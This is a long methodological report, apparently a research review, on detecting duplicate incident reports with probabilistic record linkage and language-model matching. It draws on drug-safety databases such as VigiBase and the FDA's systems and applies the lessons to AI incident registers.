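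The thresholds can be set by weighing the harm of each kind of error against the effort of a human review, an approach that Binette and Steorts trace to a 1968 paper by Benjamin Tepping. Suppose a false merge is as bad as ten reviews. Linking a pair with match probability p without review then has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p) reviews, which is less than one review only if p is above 0.9. If a missed match is as bad as 20 reviews, rejecting the pair without review has an expected loss of 20 × p reviews, which is less than one review only if p is below 0.05. An analyst who thinks a false merge is as bad as 100 reviews would need a probability above 0.99 to link a pair automatically. Even the pairs that agree on everything would then go to a person, who would still have only about 36 pairs to read.

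In practice, people often choose thresholds less formally. Binette and Steorts report that staff on the 1990 US census set them by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs, partly because error rates calculated from the theory are often wrong when its assumptions fail. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has also had trouble with calculated thresholds. Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, calculated a threshold from the scores of known duplicates, the scores of random pairs and an assumed duplicate rate of 5%. Barrett and colleagues report that thresholds calculated this way were unstable and tended to rise over time, so the centre switched to using the average score of known duplicates as the threshold. This is simpler, but if scores are spread evenly around the average, half of the known duplicates fall below it.

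### The hit-miss model

The basic calculation gives every agreement on a field the same factor, whatever the value. Agreement on a rare value should count for more, since it is less likely to be a coincidence. Winkler makes this point about surnames in *Frequency-Based Matching in the Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, and the original theory already allowed for it. The hit-miss model, which Norén adapted for drug reports from Copas and Hilton's *Record Linkage* (1990), includes this adjustment.

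In the model, each incident has a true value for a field, which nobody observes directly. A record can contain the true value (a hit), a value drawn at random from all the values in the database (a miss), or nothing (a blank). If 5% of records have a miss for the developer and none are blank, the chance that two records of one incident both have hits is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. In the other 9.75% of cases, at least one record has a miss, and the two agree only by luck.

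If a developer accounts for half of all records, the chance that a matching record also names it is 0.9025 + 0.0975 × 0.5, or about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for an unrelated record. Agreement on that developer therefore multiplies the odds of a match by about 1.9. For a developer with 2% of the records, the factor is about 45. A disagreement multiplies the odds by 0.0975, whichever developers the records name.

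A matching model can give too much weight to agreement on a rare value. In Norén's model for the World Health Organization's drug database, agreement on the United States as the reporting country only doubled the odds that two reports were duplicates, while agreement on Iceland multiplied them by more than 350,000. Barrett and colleagues removed the country field from the newest version because it effectively lowered the threshold for countries with few reports, which don't necessarily have more duplicates. An AI incident register could have the same problem with a small developer. If the developer's only two incidents happen in the same month, an analyst could wrongly merge them because the name is rare.

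How much a mismatch in a field should lower the odds that two reports are duplicates depends on how often true duplicates disagree on that field. In Norén's data, a mismatched drug multiplied the odds by about 0.2, but a mismatched side effect only by about 0.6, because describing a side effect takes judgement and two doctors may choose different terms. Choosing the category of an AI incident also takes judgement, so a mismatch there should probably lower the odds less than a mismatch in the developer's name.

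#### Near misses and missing values

For dates and ages, Norén added another kind of error, in which the recorded value is close to the true one, so two dates a week apart lose fewer points than two dates a year apart. In the 400-pair example, the analyst could replace the yes-or-no test with three levels. Suppose the dates are 4 to 30 days apart in 8% of matching pairs and 14% of other pairs, and further apart in 2% of matching pairs and 84% of other pairs. The filings dated 1 March and 10 March would then have a match probability of about 0.26 instead of 0.06, which moves them higher up the list for review but doesn't settle the case. A pair with dates more than 30 days apart would have a probability of about 0.01.

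A partial date can also help match reports. A news story that says only that an incident happened "in July" still fits a filing dated 12 July better than one dated 12 October. In Norén's model, a matching year and month count as evidence that two reports describe the same incident, but as weaker evidence than a matching full date.

A blank field has a factor of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. If one state's form has no field for the developer, the calculation omits the factor of 4.95, and the probability that a pair agreeing on date and category describes one incident falls from 0.97 to about 0.86. Treating blanks this way also prevents two nearly empty reports from looking like duplicates just because the few words in them are the same.

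#### Correlated fields

If two fields tend to agree together, multiplying their factors counts some of the evidence twice. Suppose the forms also had a field for the model's name, with m at 0.95 and u at 0.1. Two records with the same model nearly always have the same developer, so agreement on developer adds almost nothing to agreement on model, and the correct factor for both is about 9.5. Multiplying the two factors would give 4.95 × 9.5, or about 47.

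Norén's correction for drug reports measures how much more often two values appear together than they would by chance, and subtracts points accordingly. It handles values two at a time because there is rarely enough data to estimate larger combinations. Fellegi and Sunter believed that their method would tolerate correlated fields if the records contained enough identifying information. In a 2019 study that Binette and Steorts discuss, modelling the correlations helped when the fields were weak but made little difference when they were strong, which supports this view. AI incident reports have weak fields, so the correction is likely to matter for them.

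### Blocking

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of records. Comparing each of the 1,460 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in spring 2026 with each of the OECD's 9,218 would take about 13.5 million comparisons. Blocking reduces this number by comparing only records that already agree on something, such as an approximate date. If the records were spread evenly over ten years, comparing only those dated within 30 days of each other would leave about 225,000 pairs.

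All other pairs count as non-matches without anyone comparing them. Fellegi and Sunter show that blocking therefore lowers the rate of false merges and raises the rate of missed matches. An analyst who blocks on a field assumes that it contains no errors. Blocking on the developer's name, for example, would have separated Hugging Face's first statement about the July breach, which named no developer, from OpenAI's. It is safer to use several rules, such as "same developer and month" or "same victim", and compare two records if they satisfy any one of them.

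The Uppsala Monitoring Centre compares two drug reports only if they share at least one drug and at least one broad class of side effect. According to Barrett and colleagues, its software compares about a billion pairs per second on one rented machine, so it could compare the two AI databases in a fraction of a second. AI incident records therefore don't need blocking to save computing time when the comparison is a simple sum of weights. Blocking is useful when a person or a large language model has to read each pair.

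### From pairs to groups

Judging each pair separately can produce impossible results. In the earlier example, two hospital networks fail two days apart. Suppose the developer reports each incident to both California and New York. All four cross-state pairs agree on developer, date and category, so each has a match probability of 0.97, although only two of the four can be true matches. When Matthew Jaro linked a 1985 test census to a follow-up survey, he solved this problem by allowing each record in at most one pair and choosing the set of pairs with the highest total weight. In the hospital example, this method gives two links and the correct count of two incidents. The analyst would still need the exact dates or the descriptions to tell which filings belong together.

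The method assumes that neither register contains duplicates. This assumption fails if a nurse and a developer both report the same incident to California, or if the EU accepts one series of reports for several similar incidents. The analyst then has to allow groups of any size, and chains of matches can contradict each other. For example, record A may seem to match B, and B may seem to match C, but A may not seem to match C.

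One solution is to group all records connected by any series of links. This works well for follow-up reports, where the first and last may look very different but each resembles the one in between. However, it can merge separate incidents when an article describes a trend. If the OECD's composite entry of 10 August is linked to a record of OpenAI's breach and to a record of Anthropic's, the two breaches are treated as one incident.

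The opposite solution is to require every record in a group to match every other. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Deduplication through vigiMatch* explains that the Centre does this and then keeps the most complete report to represent the group. Under this rule, the trend article could be grouped with OpenAI's record or Anthropic's, but not both. However, the first and last of a series of follow-up reports might end up in different groups, and the incident would count twice.

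When judgements about pairs of records conflict, correlation clustering looks for the grouping that keeps as many links as possible inside groups and as many non-links as possible between them. If A is linked to B and B to C, but A is not linked to C, the method does not favour one grouping. Putting all three records together respects two of the three judgements, and so does separating A or C from the other two. An analyst then has to weigh the judgements by their strength or read the records.

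Another approach assigns probabilities to whole groupings of records instead of pairs. Binette and Steorts describe a 2014 model by Mauricio Sadinle that considers only groupings without contradictions. An analyst can then report, for instance, a 70% chance that three records describe two incidents, and carry that uncertainty into the total incident count. This approach takes much more computation, though that would hardly matter for a register with a few dozen records.

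### What is different about frontier AI

Very few companies develop frontier models, so a shared developer name is weak evidence that two reports describe the same incident. If five developers each had a fifth of all incidents, two unrelated reports would name the same developer 20% of the time. If one developer had half of all incidents and ten others had 5% each, the figure would be 27.5%. In a national drug database, by contrast, two random reports rarely share an uncommon drug.

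Dates can also be weaker evidence than they seem, because incidents may come in bursts. If all 40 filings in the example concerned the same 30-day month, two unrelated dates would fall within three days of each other about 22% of the time, not 1.9%. The match probability for a pair that agrees on everything would then fall from 0.97 to about 0.72, at a time when the count is likely to attract the most attention.

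People can check every pair of records in a small register. A register with 100 records has 4,950 possible pairs, which would take about 83 hours to check at one minute each. Sorting the records by developer and date would make this much faster. The 400 pairs in the example would take less than seven hours. Officials with access to the reports could also call the developer and ask whether two reports describe the same incident, which no statistical method can replace. The theory still helps them decide which pairs to read first and which details a reporting form should include.

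The main obstacle to using the method on AI incidents is the lack of confirmed duplicates. Almost all pairs in a database are non-matches, so an analyst can estimate u from random pairs, but estimating m requires pairs that are known to match. Norén had only 38 groups of known duplicates from a database of about three million reports. No public set of confirmed duplicates exists for the legally required AI reports.

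Suppose an analyst confirms 15 matching pairs and finds that the dates agree in 13. The true value of m could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.98. In the example, this uncertainty matters most for the pairs that are already hardest to judge. A pair that disagrees only on the date could have a match probability as low as 1% or as high as 20%, while the probability for a pair that agrees on all three fields would be between 95% and 97%.

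The expectation-maximisation algorithm can estimate m without confirmed pairs. A program starts with a guess at m and u, calculates each pair's probability of matching, re-estimates m and u from those probabilities, and repeats until the values settle. It works best with large files and strong fields. Fellegi and Sunter warned that estimates made from the files themselves could vary considerably when the files are small, and two sets of 20 filings are very small. An analyst might do better to borrow a cautious value of m from another field and check whether changing it alters the result.

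### Comparing descriptions

The fields on a form leave out most of what a report contains. The written description may mention a hospital, a software fault or an unusual sequence of events that identifies the incident at once. Software can compare descriptions by converting each one into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

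Text similarity works best alongside other evidence, because separate failures of one agent can look alike and reports of the same incident can have little wording in common. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) removed repeated social media reports of AI misbehaviour by combining text similarity with the product, the type of action and a limit on the time between posts. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) uses text similarity to shortlist existing incidents that a new report might belong to, and leaves the decision to an editor.

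A large language model can read both descriptions and judge whether they describe the same incident. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which a blocking step that needs little compute selects candidate pairs and a language model then scores each one. This approach is attractive for AI incidents because it needs few or no labelled duplicates. Earlier neural networks had to learn from many labelled pairs, as *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes, while large language models do well without any examples. The disadvantage is that, unlike with the Fellegi-Sunter method, an analyst cannot inspect how much weight the model gives to a date or a name.

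How the analyst prompts the model also affects the result. Bopardikar, Wang and Zou (2025), in *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model*, had a model first list what agrees and disagrees, then pick the most important fields, and then decide. This improved accuracy on several standard datasets but not all. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) cites a study in which showing the model several candidates at once worked better than asking about one pair at a time. Showing several candidates makes sense for incidents because a filing that fits one record fairly well may fit another much better.

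Even a language model with a low error rate can produce many false matches when it compares many pairs. Suppose a model correctly flags 95% of matching pairs and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among the 400 pairs, it would flag about 14 true matches and 8 false ones, so more than a third of the flagged pairs would be wrong. On the 13.5 million pairs from the two public databases, the same 2% rate would produce about 270,000 false matches. Blocking or a first screening by date and developer is therefore necessary for accuracy as well as cost.

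An analyst can treat the model's answer as one more field, with m at 0.95 and u at 0.02. A "same" answer then multiplies the odds by 47.5. For the pair whose dates disagreed because one was the date of discovery, the probability would rise from 0.06 to about 0.75. This increase is somewhat too large, because the model's input includes the dates and names that the other fields already cover.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* cites an earlier test in which no model, including GPT-4 from 2023, gave all the same answers in two identical runs. Repeating the question helps, but the benefit depends on which answers the analyst checks. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) had a model recheck AI incident pairs twice when its first answer was "same", and used the majority answer. If each run were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others,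 false merges would fall from 10% to about 2% of non-matching pairs. Missed matches would rise from 10% to 11% of matching pairs, because the rechecks can overturn a correct "same" but the model never reconsiders a first answer of "different". Runs of one model on the same text tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

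## Tests of duplicate detection on drug safety reports

Researchers have tested record linkage on drug safety reports since the 2000s, mostly by measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, and low precision leads to false merges. Recall is the share of duplicate pairs that the method flags, and low recall leads to missed matches.

The largest tests use VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, which held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026, according to Barrett and colleagues. Regulators search such databases for side effects that are reported unexpectedly often with one drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) warns that common search methods can flag a drug and side effect pair with as few as three reports,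 so one or two duplicates can create a false alarm. In one FDA case, 28 of 141 reports linking quinine to a blood disorder were duplicates.

### How one case reaches several databases

A company that learns of a serious side effect may have to report it to regulators in many of the countries where it sells the drug. Those regulators can forward their reports to VigiBase. Janiczak and colleagues explain that a second company selling the same drug may then find the case in a regulator's database and have to report it again.

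Van Stekelenborg, Kara and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Case Safety Report Replication*, measured the first of these steps at seven drug companies, whose reports make up about 20% of the FDA's database. Over roughly three years, from 2018 to 2020, the companies produced about 2.5 million case versions (first reports and updates) and submitted them to health authorities 7.6 million times, an average of 3.0 submissions per version. The average was higher for serious cases and for cases from medical journals. At the five companies that gave a full breakdown, about 12% of versions went to ten or more authorities, and these versions accounted for about 40% of submissions.

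The authorities did not all receive the same information. Almost every recipient of a case got the first version, but by the sixth, a median of 30% of recipients had missed at least one version, with individual companies ranging from about 10% to more than 50%. Reporting rules differ, so an update can be reportable in one country and not in another. The optional amendments under the American AI laws could also leave recipients with different versions of the same report.

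The set of recipients also varied. Among versions that went to exactly three authorities, the three most common combinations covered 78% of submissions at one company but only 28% at another. An analyst who finds a case in two countries therefore can't assume that a particular third country has it too. Actual copying is probably higher than these figures, because van Stekelenborg and colleagues did not count reports that authorities passed on to each other.

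### Early tests on VigiBase

In 2007, Norén, Bate and colleagues published the journal version of their hit-miss method, which gives more weight to agreement on rare values. In a test, the method found 63% of known duplicates, with a precision of 71%. It did better when given a report that had a known duplicate, ranking that duplicate first 94.7% of the time. Ranking is easier because the program doesn't have to decide whether a duplicate exists. For a small AI incident register, ranking may be enough, since an official can read the most similar earlier record each time a new report arrives.

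The Uppsala Monitoring Centre turned this method into vigiMatch, the software it uses on VigiBase. In *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*, Tregunno, Fink and colleagues (2014) compared vigiMatch with the fixed rules that national regulators were using. They ran vigiMatch on reports from 2000 to 2010 and sent the suspected duplicates from three countries to those countries' national centres. Staff there judged whether the reports were duplicates and checked whether their own system had already found them.

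| Country | Reports that vigiMatch flagged | Flagged reports that were confirmed or likely duplicates | Confirmed duplicates that the national centre had not known about |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.4% | 86% | 60% |
| Denmark | 1.0% | 64% | 38% |
| Spain | 0.7% | 33% | 89% |

All three centres had missed many duplicates despite routine screening. Barrett and colleagues write that the rules had flagged some of these, but staff overwhelmed by false alarms had misclassified them. A method that flags fewer pairs can therefore find more duplicates in practice, because staff have time to read each pair properly.

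However, the centres reviewed only what vigiMatch had flagged, so the results don't show how many duplicates the national rules found but vigiMatch missed.

Most of the false alarms were connected in some way, such as coming from the same reporter. Fewer than 10% of the flagged reports in each country were completely unrelated. In Spain, only a third were duplicates, so more than half were related reports of separate cases.

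Across all countries, vigiMatch flagged 2.5% of the reports that contained enough information to compare. The rate was 11% for reports from medical journals, 5% for reports of deaths and 0.5% for reports from consumers and others who were not health professionals. Kiguba and colleagues apply the 2.5% rate to the more than 30 million reports in VigiBase and estimate that about 750,000 are duplicates. That estimate is uncertain because the 2.5% were only suspected duplicates, and vigiMatch could assess only about half of the 3.7 million reports in the study. National rates also varied widely, from under 1% in Spain to 15% in Austria and the Czech Republic.

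If AI incidents follow the same pattern, deaths will have more duplicates than minor harms. A raw count of records would then exaggerate the share of incidents that are fatal.

### The FDA's tests

The FDA developed its own linkage algorithm, which also uses the written description in each report. The FDA applies it to all old and new drug reports, according to HHS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, an entry in a US government inventory of AI systems.

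The algorithm's performance has depended heavily on the data. A 2017 version found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports, with a precision of 95%. Among drug reports it found only 13%, although every pair it flagged was a duplicate. *Increased Confidence in Deduplication of Drug Safety Reports* (Kreimeyer, Dang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a later version on 27 collections of reports that FDA reviewers had already searched for duplicates. Each collection concerned a particular safety question, and the median size was 281 reports. Average recall was 71% and average precision 67%, with standard deviations of 32 and 34 percentage points. With so much variation, the averages are a poor guide to how the algorithm will do on the next collection. Kreimeyer and colleagues recommend using the algorithm to supplement human review.

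The duplicates that Janiczak and colleagues studied help explain why detecting duplicates is hard. Two reviewers read each report, and a third person settled disagreements. The researchers then checked whether all the reports in each of the 237 sets of duplicates agreed on seven details.

| Detail | Sets in which all reports agreed |
|---|---|
| Country | 97% |
| Patient's sex | 94% |
| Patient's age | 89% |
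| Suspected drugs | 70% |
| Other drugs the patient took | 62% |
| Whether the outcome was serious | 60% |
| Terms for the side effects | 29% |
| All seven | 16% |

A rule requiring exact agreement on all seven details would have missed five out of six sets. The researchers searched the written descriptions for values missing from the form. Without that search, the figures for age and sex would have been 14 and 12 percentage points lower. A similar search could help with AI incident reports, since many details may appear only in the written statement.

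Janiczak and colleagues also tested how well the cosine similarity of the written descriptions separates duplicates from other reports. The median similarity was 0.87 for duplicate pairs and 0.48 for random pairs of non-duplicates. A cutoff of 0.72 correctly identified 96% of the duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 6% of the non-duplicate pairs.

That comparison was too easy, because many of the random pairs concerned different drugs and different side effects. When the researchers compared only reports from the same safety review, the median similarity for non-duplicates rose to 0.67. A cutoff of 0.76 then caught 92% of the duplicate pairs but also flagged 30% of the non-duplicate pairs. If an analyst had 100 reports about one fault in one AI model, with 50 duplicate pairs among the 4,950 possible pairs, a cutoff with these rates would flag 46 duplicate pairs and 1,470 non-duplicate pairs.

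### The new version of vigiMatch

Barrett and colleagues published a test of a new version of vigiMatch in October 2026. The old version adds up weights from the hit-miss model. The new one learns a weight for each kind of evidence from labelled examples, separately for drugs and vaccines. It still adds up the weights, so a reviewer can see which details led the program to flag a pair. The researchers trained it on part of a set of 1,817 pairs labelled by people, plus millions of random pairs that were almost certainly not duplicates.

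The new version uses several kinds of evidence that the old one lacked:

- **More dates.** The old version compares only the date on which the side effect began. The new one also collects the end date, the dates of treatment and any dates in the written description. Dates a few days apart receive partial credit. The program ignores 1 January, which some organisations used to enter when they knew only the year.
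- **Country-specific rates.** If two reports come from the same country, the program considers how common their drugs and side effects are in that country, not worldwide.
- **Earlier case numbers.** The international format for drug reports has a field for numbers that other organisations have given the case. The program checks whether a number in this field matches the number of another report.

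The researchers stopped using the patient's outcome as evidence, because an unlinked follow-up report is often filed to update the outcome. They also kept a safeguard against relying too much on drugs and side effects. The program rejects a pair if age, sex and the collected dates together count against a match, however well the rest agrees.

#### Precision

To measure precision, the researchers fed each version random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100, which a doctor then read. To measure recall, they used duplicates from their own centre and from regulators or drug safety centres in the United States, Britain, Spain and the Netherlands.

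| Method | Random pairs compared | Precision | Recall, lowest to highest test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, drugs | 22.2 billion | 41% | 24–53% |
| New version, drugs | 20.5 billion | 54% | 40–86% |
| New version, vaccines | 3.2 billion | 92% | 80–85% |

With 100 pairs in each sample, the precision figures for drugs have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The gap between 41% and 54% could therefore be partly due to chance, but the new version also found more duplicates in every test set.

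The best available program had a precision of 54%, although it wrongly flagged only 46 of 20.5 billion pairs, or about two in a billion. Duplicates are so rare among random pairs that it found only 54 true ones in the same sample, so those 46 errors made up nearly half of its results.

#### Recall

The recall figures also need some caution. The British, Spanish and Dutch centres supplied 10,438 duplicate pairs, and all but 134 came from links between case numbers, which the centres confirmed were a reliable way to find duplicates in their data. The new version also uses case numbers as evidence, so it had an advantage on these pairs. Barrett and colleagues therefore repeated the tests without that evidence, and the new version's recall was still higher than the old version's in every set.

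However, the tests may set a standard that no method could meet. National centres often remove details from a report before sharing it with VigiBase. Some confirmed duplicates look too different, or contain too little information, for even a person to recognise them from the VigiBase copies.

### False matches in one African country

The old version did much worse in some countries than its average precision suggests. Barrett and colleagues ran both versions on every possible pair of reports from three unnamed countries, two in Africa and one in Europe. The doctor read 15 of the pairs that each version flagged in each country.

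| | African country A | African country B | European country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Pairs flagged, old version | 42,933 | 1,969 | 30 |
| True duplicates in sample, old version | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Pairs flagged, new version | 409 | 137 | 21 |
| True duplicates in sample, new version | 6 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

In country A, the old version flagged 42,933 pairs, and the doctor found no duplicates in a sample of 15. The sample is small, but if 18% of the flagged pairs had been duplicates, it would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. Keeping only one report from each flagged group would have removed 5,679 reports, or 30% of the country's total, with the old version and 286 with the new one.

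The cause was the rule that rare agreements count for more. The old version judged rarity by worldwide figures, but drugs that are rare worldwide can be common in one country, for example because a public health programme gives many people the same treatment. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes two patients in an African country who had the same reaction within a day of each other after taking the same three drugs. The old version flagged their reports as duplicates, although the patients were of different sexes and had very different weights. Neither the reaction nor the drugs were rare in that country, where about one in six reports mentioned the reaction and one in four mentioned at least one of the drugs.

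Country-specific rates reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Only 6 of the 15 pairs in the new sample from country A were duplicates, so most of the 409 flagged pairs may still be false matches. The correction for correlated details can also make the program miss duplicates. In one pair of vaccine reports that a reviewer considered duplicates, the matching vaccines and reactions added about 17 points to the score before the program applied its learned weights. The correction then subtracted about 22, because these vaccines and reactions nearly always appeared together in that country. As a result, agreement on eight reactions and three products counted against a match, and the program missed the pair.

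### How reliable case numbers are

Shared case numbers do not make duplicate detection unnecessary. The drug report format has fields for the numbers that others have given a case, and a company or regulator that passes on a report can fill them in. In VigiBase, however, Barrett and colleagues could link only about 65,000 pairs of reports this way. In a preliminary check, they estimated that 76% of the pairs linked by case number were true duplicates.

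Some of the errors arise because organisations use similar numbering systems, so a plain number such as 100356 can belong to unrelated cases in two countries. The researchers therefore accepted only numbers that began with one of 30 recognised prefixes, mostly country codes such as "DE-" or "FR-". This made accidental matches less likely but excluded any genuine links based on numbers without those prefixes.

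Case numbers are limited more by their low coverage than by their errors. At the rate it found true duplicates in random pairs, the new version would find roughly 950,000 duplicate pairs among all 27 million drug reports. If 76% of the 65,000 linked pairs are duplicates, case numbers identify about 49,000, or around one for every 19 that the program would find. In the precision test, only one of the 100 flagged drug pairs and four of the 100 flagged vaccine pairs had a matching case number. All five were true duplicates that the program would have flagged without the number.

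Barrett and colleagues therefore treat a matching number as strong evidence but not proof. The EU's draft form for high-risk AI systems has no field for other authorities' reference numbers. Such a field would help link AI incident reports, though the drug data suggest that many filers would leave it blank. Each number should also include the name of the issuing office. If California and New York both number their reports from 1, matching on the number alone would link unrelated incidents.

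### The limits of human review

The precision figures depend on the judgement of the doctor who read the flagged pairs. A second researcher labelled the same pairs independently, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two reviewers each called half of the pairs duplicates, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.67 would mean that they agreed on about 84%.

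In the earlier version of the study, Barrett and colleagues told reviewers to choose "as if you had to place a bet", since they usually could not know the answer without asking the national centre. Besides "duplicate" and "non-duplicate", reviewers could choose "otherwise related". This covered different side effects in one patient, members of one family, cases from one lawsuit, and children who received a vaccine at the same school event, but not people who had merely taken part in the same vaccination campaign.

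Some of the program's apparent mistakes may be correct. It flagged two reports about male patients that listed the same three drugs and the same two reactions. The reports were nearly identical and could well have described one patient. But neither gave an age or a date, so the reviewer labelled them non-duplicates for lack of evidence, and the pair counted as a false match.

In another example, the program missed a duplicate that a person could recognize. Two reports described the same illness in detail, and both descriptions gave the patient's age as 48, but the age entered on one form was 42 or 43. The illness had lasted several years, so the filer may have entered the age at which it began. The difference in age triggered the program's safeguard, so the program rejected the pair.

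### Master cases

Once reviewers confirm a duplicate, regulators combine the information without deleting the original reports. The European Medicines Agency describes two ways to do this. An organisation can choose one existing report as the master case and add details found only in the others, or it can create a new master case from all of them, as the Agency itself does. Either way, the master case lists the reference numbers of all the originals. Analysts use only the master case when they count reports or look for new side effects.

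Keeping the original reports lets staff attach a follow-up that arrives under an old number to the right original and then update the master case. It also lets them separate two reports again if they turn out to describe different patients.

The Agency requires a person to confirm every suspected duplicate. If the evidence remains unclear, staff must treat the reports as separate cases, which avoids losing real cases but leaves some duplicates in the count. Staff also record when they decide that two reports are not duplicates, so that nobody has to investigate the same pair again.

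Another field in the drug report format lists cases that are related but distinct, such as two reactions that share a common cause. An AI incident register could use such a field to link reports from two hospitals that experienced the same fault in the same model. A later reviewer would then know that someone had already considered merging the two records and decided against it.

When sources conflict, the Agency's staff first try to get clarification. If they cannot, they describe both accounts in the written part of the master case. Janiczak and colleagues found no published research on whether analysts should then base statistics on the earliest report, the most complete one or a combination. For AI incidents, the choice could change the year in which an incident is counted or the number of people recorded as injured.

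The Uppsala Monitoring Centre can't ask people to check millions of pairs, so its search tool for VigiBase lets users choose whether to exclude suspected duplicates. The reports stay in the database either way. The Centre warns users to interpret the results carefully when many reports come from a mass treatment programme, such as one against tuberculosis.

### What carries over to AI incidents

The false matches in the African countries are the most useful warning for AI incident databases, because a flaw in one widely used model could produce hundreds of similar incidents. Suppose that accidental deletion of files accounts for 2% of all incidents in a database but 40% of one developer's. If two reports about that developer both describe this type of failure, the hit-miss model with 5% errors would multiply their odds of matching by about 45 using the overall rate, but by only about 2.4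 using the developer's own rate. Analysts should therefore use rates for the developer or model when they have enough reports to estimate them.

The good results for vaccines don't show that the new version of vigiMatch can handle the most extreme bursts of similar reports. Barrett and colleagues excluded COVID-19 vaccines from their study because these vaccines had so many reports and such unusual patterns. This removed the largest vaccination campaign in the data, which accounted for about 7 million of the 36 million reports then in VigiBase. One faulty update to an AI model with hundreds of millions of users could cause a similar burst.

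AI incidents also lack an equivalent of the patient's age and sex, which agree in most sets of duplicates and help to rule out false matches. The name of the affected organisation, the location or the exact time of a failure could serve the same purpose, but the state laws don't require any of these. A program that uses only the required fields would therefore probably perform worse than the drug figures suggest. The vaccine results are somewhat encouraging, because precision was 92% even though age and sex contributed less to the scores than they did for drugs.

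Duplicate detection is easier in AI registers because they are much smaller. The 27 million drug reports in the study form about 360 trillion pairs, compared with 4,950 for 100 AI incident reports. Duplicates would also make up a much larger share of the pairs. In the earlier example of two states with 20 filings each, 15 of the 400 pairs were matches, whereas the new vigiMatch found fewer than three true duplicates per billion random pairs of drug reports. A program that wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand would be useless on VigiBase, but in a register of 100 AI reports it would produce about five false alarms, which an official could check in a few minutes.

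The shortage of confirmed duplicates will take longer to overcome. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre took almost two decades to build its current collection of labelled pairs. Offices that receive AI incident reports could start such a collection now by recording every pair their staff investigate, including those that turn out to be separate incidents.

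## What has been found when AI incident records are grouped and merged

Researchers who merge AI incident databases usually have nobody to ask whether two reports describe the same incident, whereas a drug regulator can often ask a national centre whether two reports describe the same patient. The researchers compare dates and text, or read the records and decide for themselves. The studies below all use public material, such as news articles, social media posts, security advisories and existing databases. None of the studies links the confidential reports that developers file with governments.

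### How editors form an incident

A person decides whether each new submission to the AI Incident Database belongs to an existing incident. One of the oldest entries concerns an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a machine punctured a can of bear repellent in December 2018. Two articles under this entry, which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* reproduces, have different numbers in their headlines: 54 workers treated in one and 24 sent to hospital in the other. Both can be right, since according to a passage quoted in *Whose Risks Count?*, another 30 workers were treated at the scene. An editor can work this out quickly, but a program that compares the number of victims would treat the difference as evidence against a match.

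Long-running episodes are harder to divide into incidents. Paeth and colleagues describe separate entries for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine and for a Kremlin-linked campaign in Latin America. The database also has an entry for a single deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person) that targeted Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Editors give an event its own entry when enough has been published about it, and otherwise record the campaign as a whole. The deepfake could therefore be counted twice, once by itself and once as part of a campaign, even though neither record is a duplicate of the other.

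According to Paeth and colleagues, journalists sometimes combine several incidents into one larger narrative and leave out the details that would separate them. Database editors then have little choice but to record the narrative.

Even a record that a person wrote can contain more than one event. One record in the data for *Whose Risks Count?* describes an August 2023 glitch in which Snapchat's chatbot posted a meaningless image to users' feeds. The same record mentions a test from the previous April, in which the chatbot gave minors inappropriate advice. Another record covers a study which found that speech recognition systems from five companies all made more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers. This record counts as one incident because one study revealed the problem, although a database organised by company could reasonably list five.

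### How the OECD monitor forms an incident

The OECD's monitor starts with a news service's groups of articles, which have not yet been checked for harm. Language models then sort these groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, as Mengesha and colleagues explain. Because the monitor uses a four-day window, the number of entries depends partly on when the coverage appears.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, and newspapers report his death on 3 March. The monitor groups articles from the next few days into the same entry. His family sues in June, a magazine publishes an investigation in September, and the company settles the following January. Each later development can start a new entry, because the monitor's check for similar earlier events may not connect a story about a settlement with one about a death. Mengesha and colleagues note that coverage of one incident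 often continues for months or years, and they expect the four-day window to have a real effect on the monitor's counts.

The monitor's filters also let through trend stories, which combine several cases, explain a pattern or warn of a possible weakness. A series of lawsuits is likely to produce many of these stories, because each new case gives reporters a reason to list the earlier ones.

Mengesha and colleagues extended their search for chatbots and self-harm to the monitor's American cases and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, one identifiable individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Someone who relied on the raw entries would have reported a nearly tenfold increase.

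The 85 entries reduced to four cases, but this does not establish a rate of 21 records per incident, because the researchers do not give separate figures for composite stories and duplicates. The topic is also extreme, involving deaths, teenagers and famous companies. A minor failure at an obscure firm might get only one article and one entry.

The monitor is awkward for outsiders to check because its website limits each download to 100 results. The researchers had to combine several downloads covering different periods. The AI Incident Database publishes complete snapshots, which is one reason most tests of grouping have used its data.

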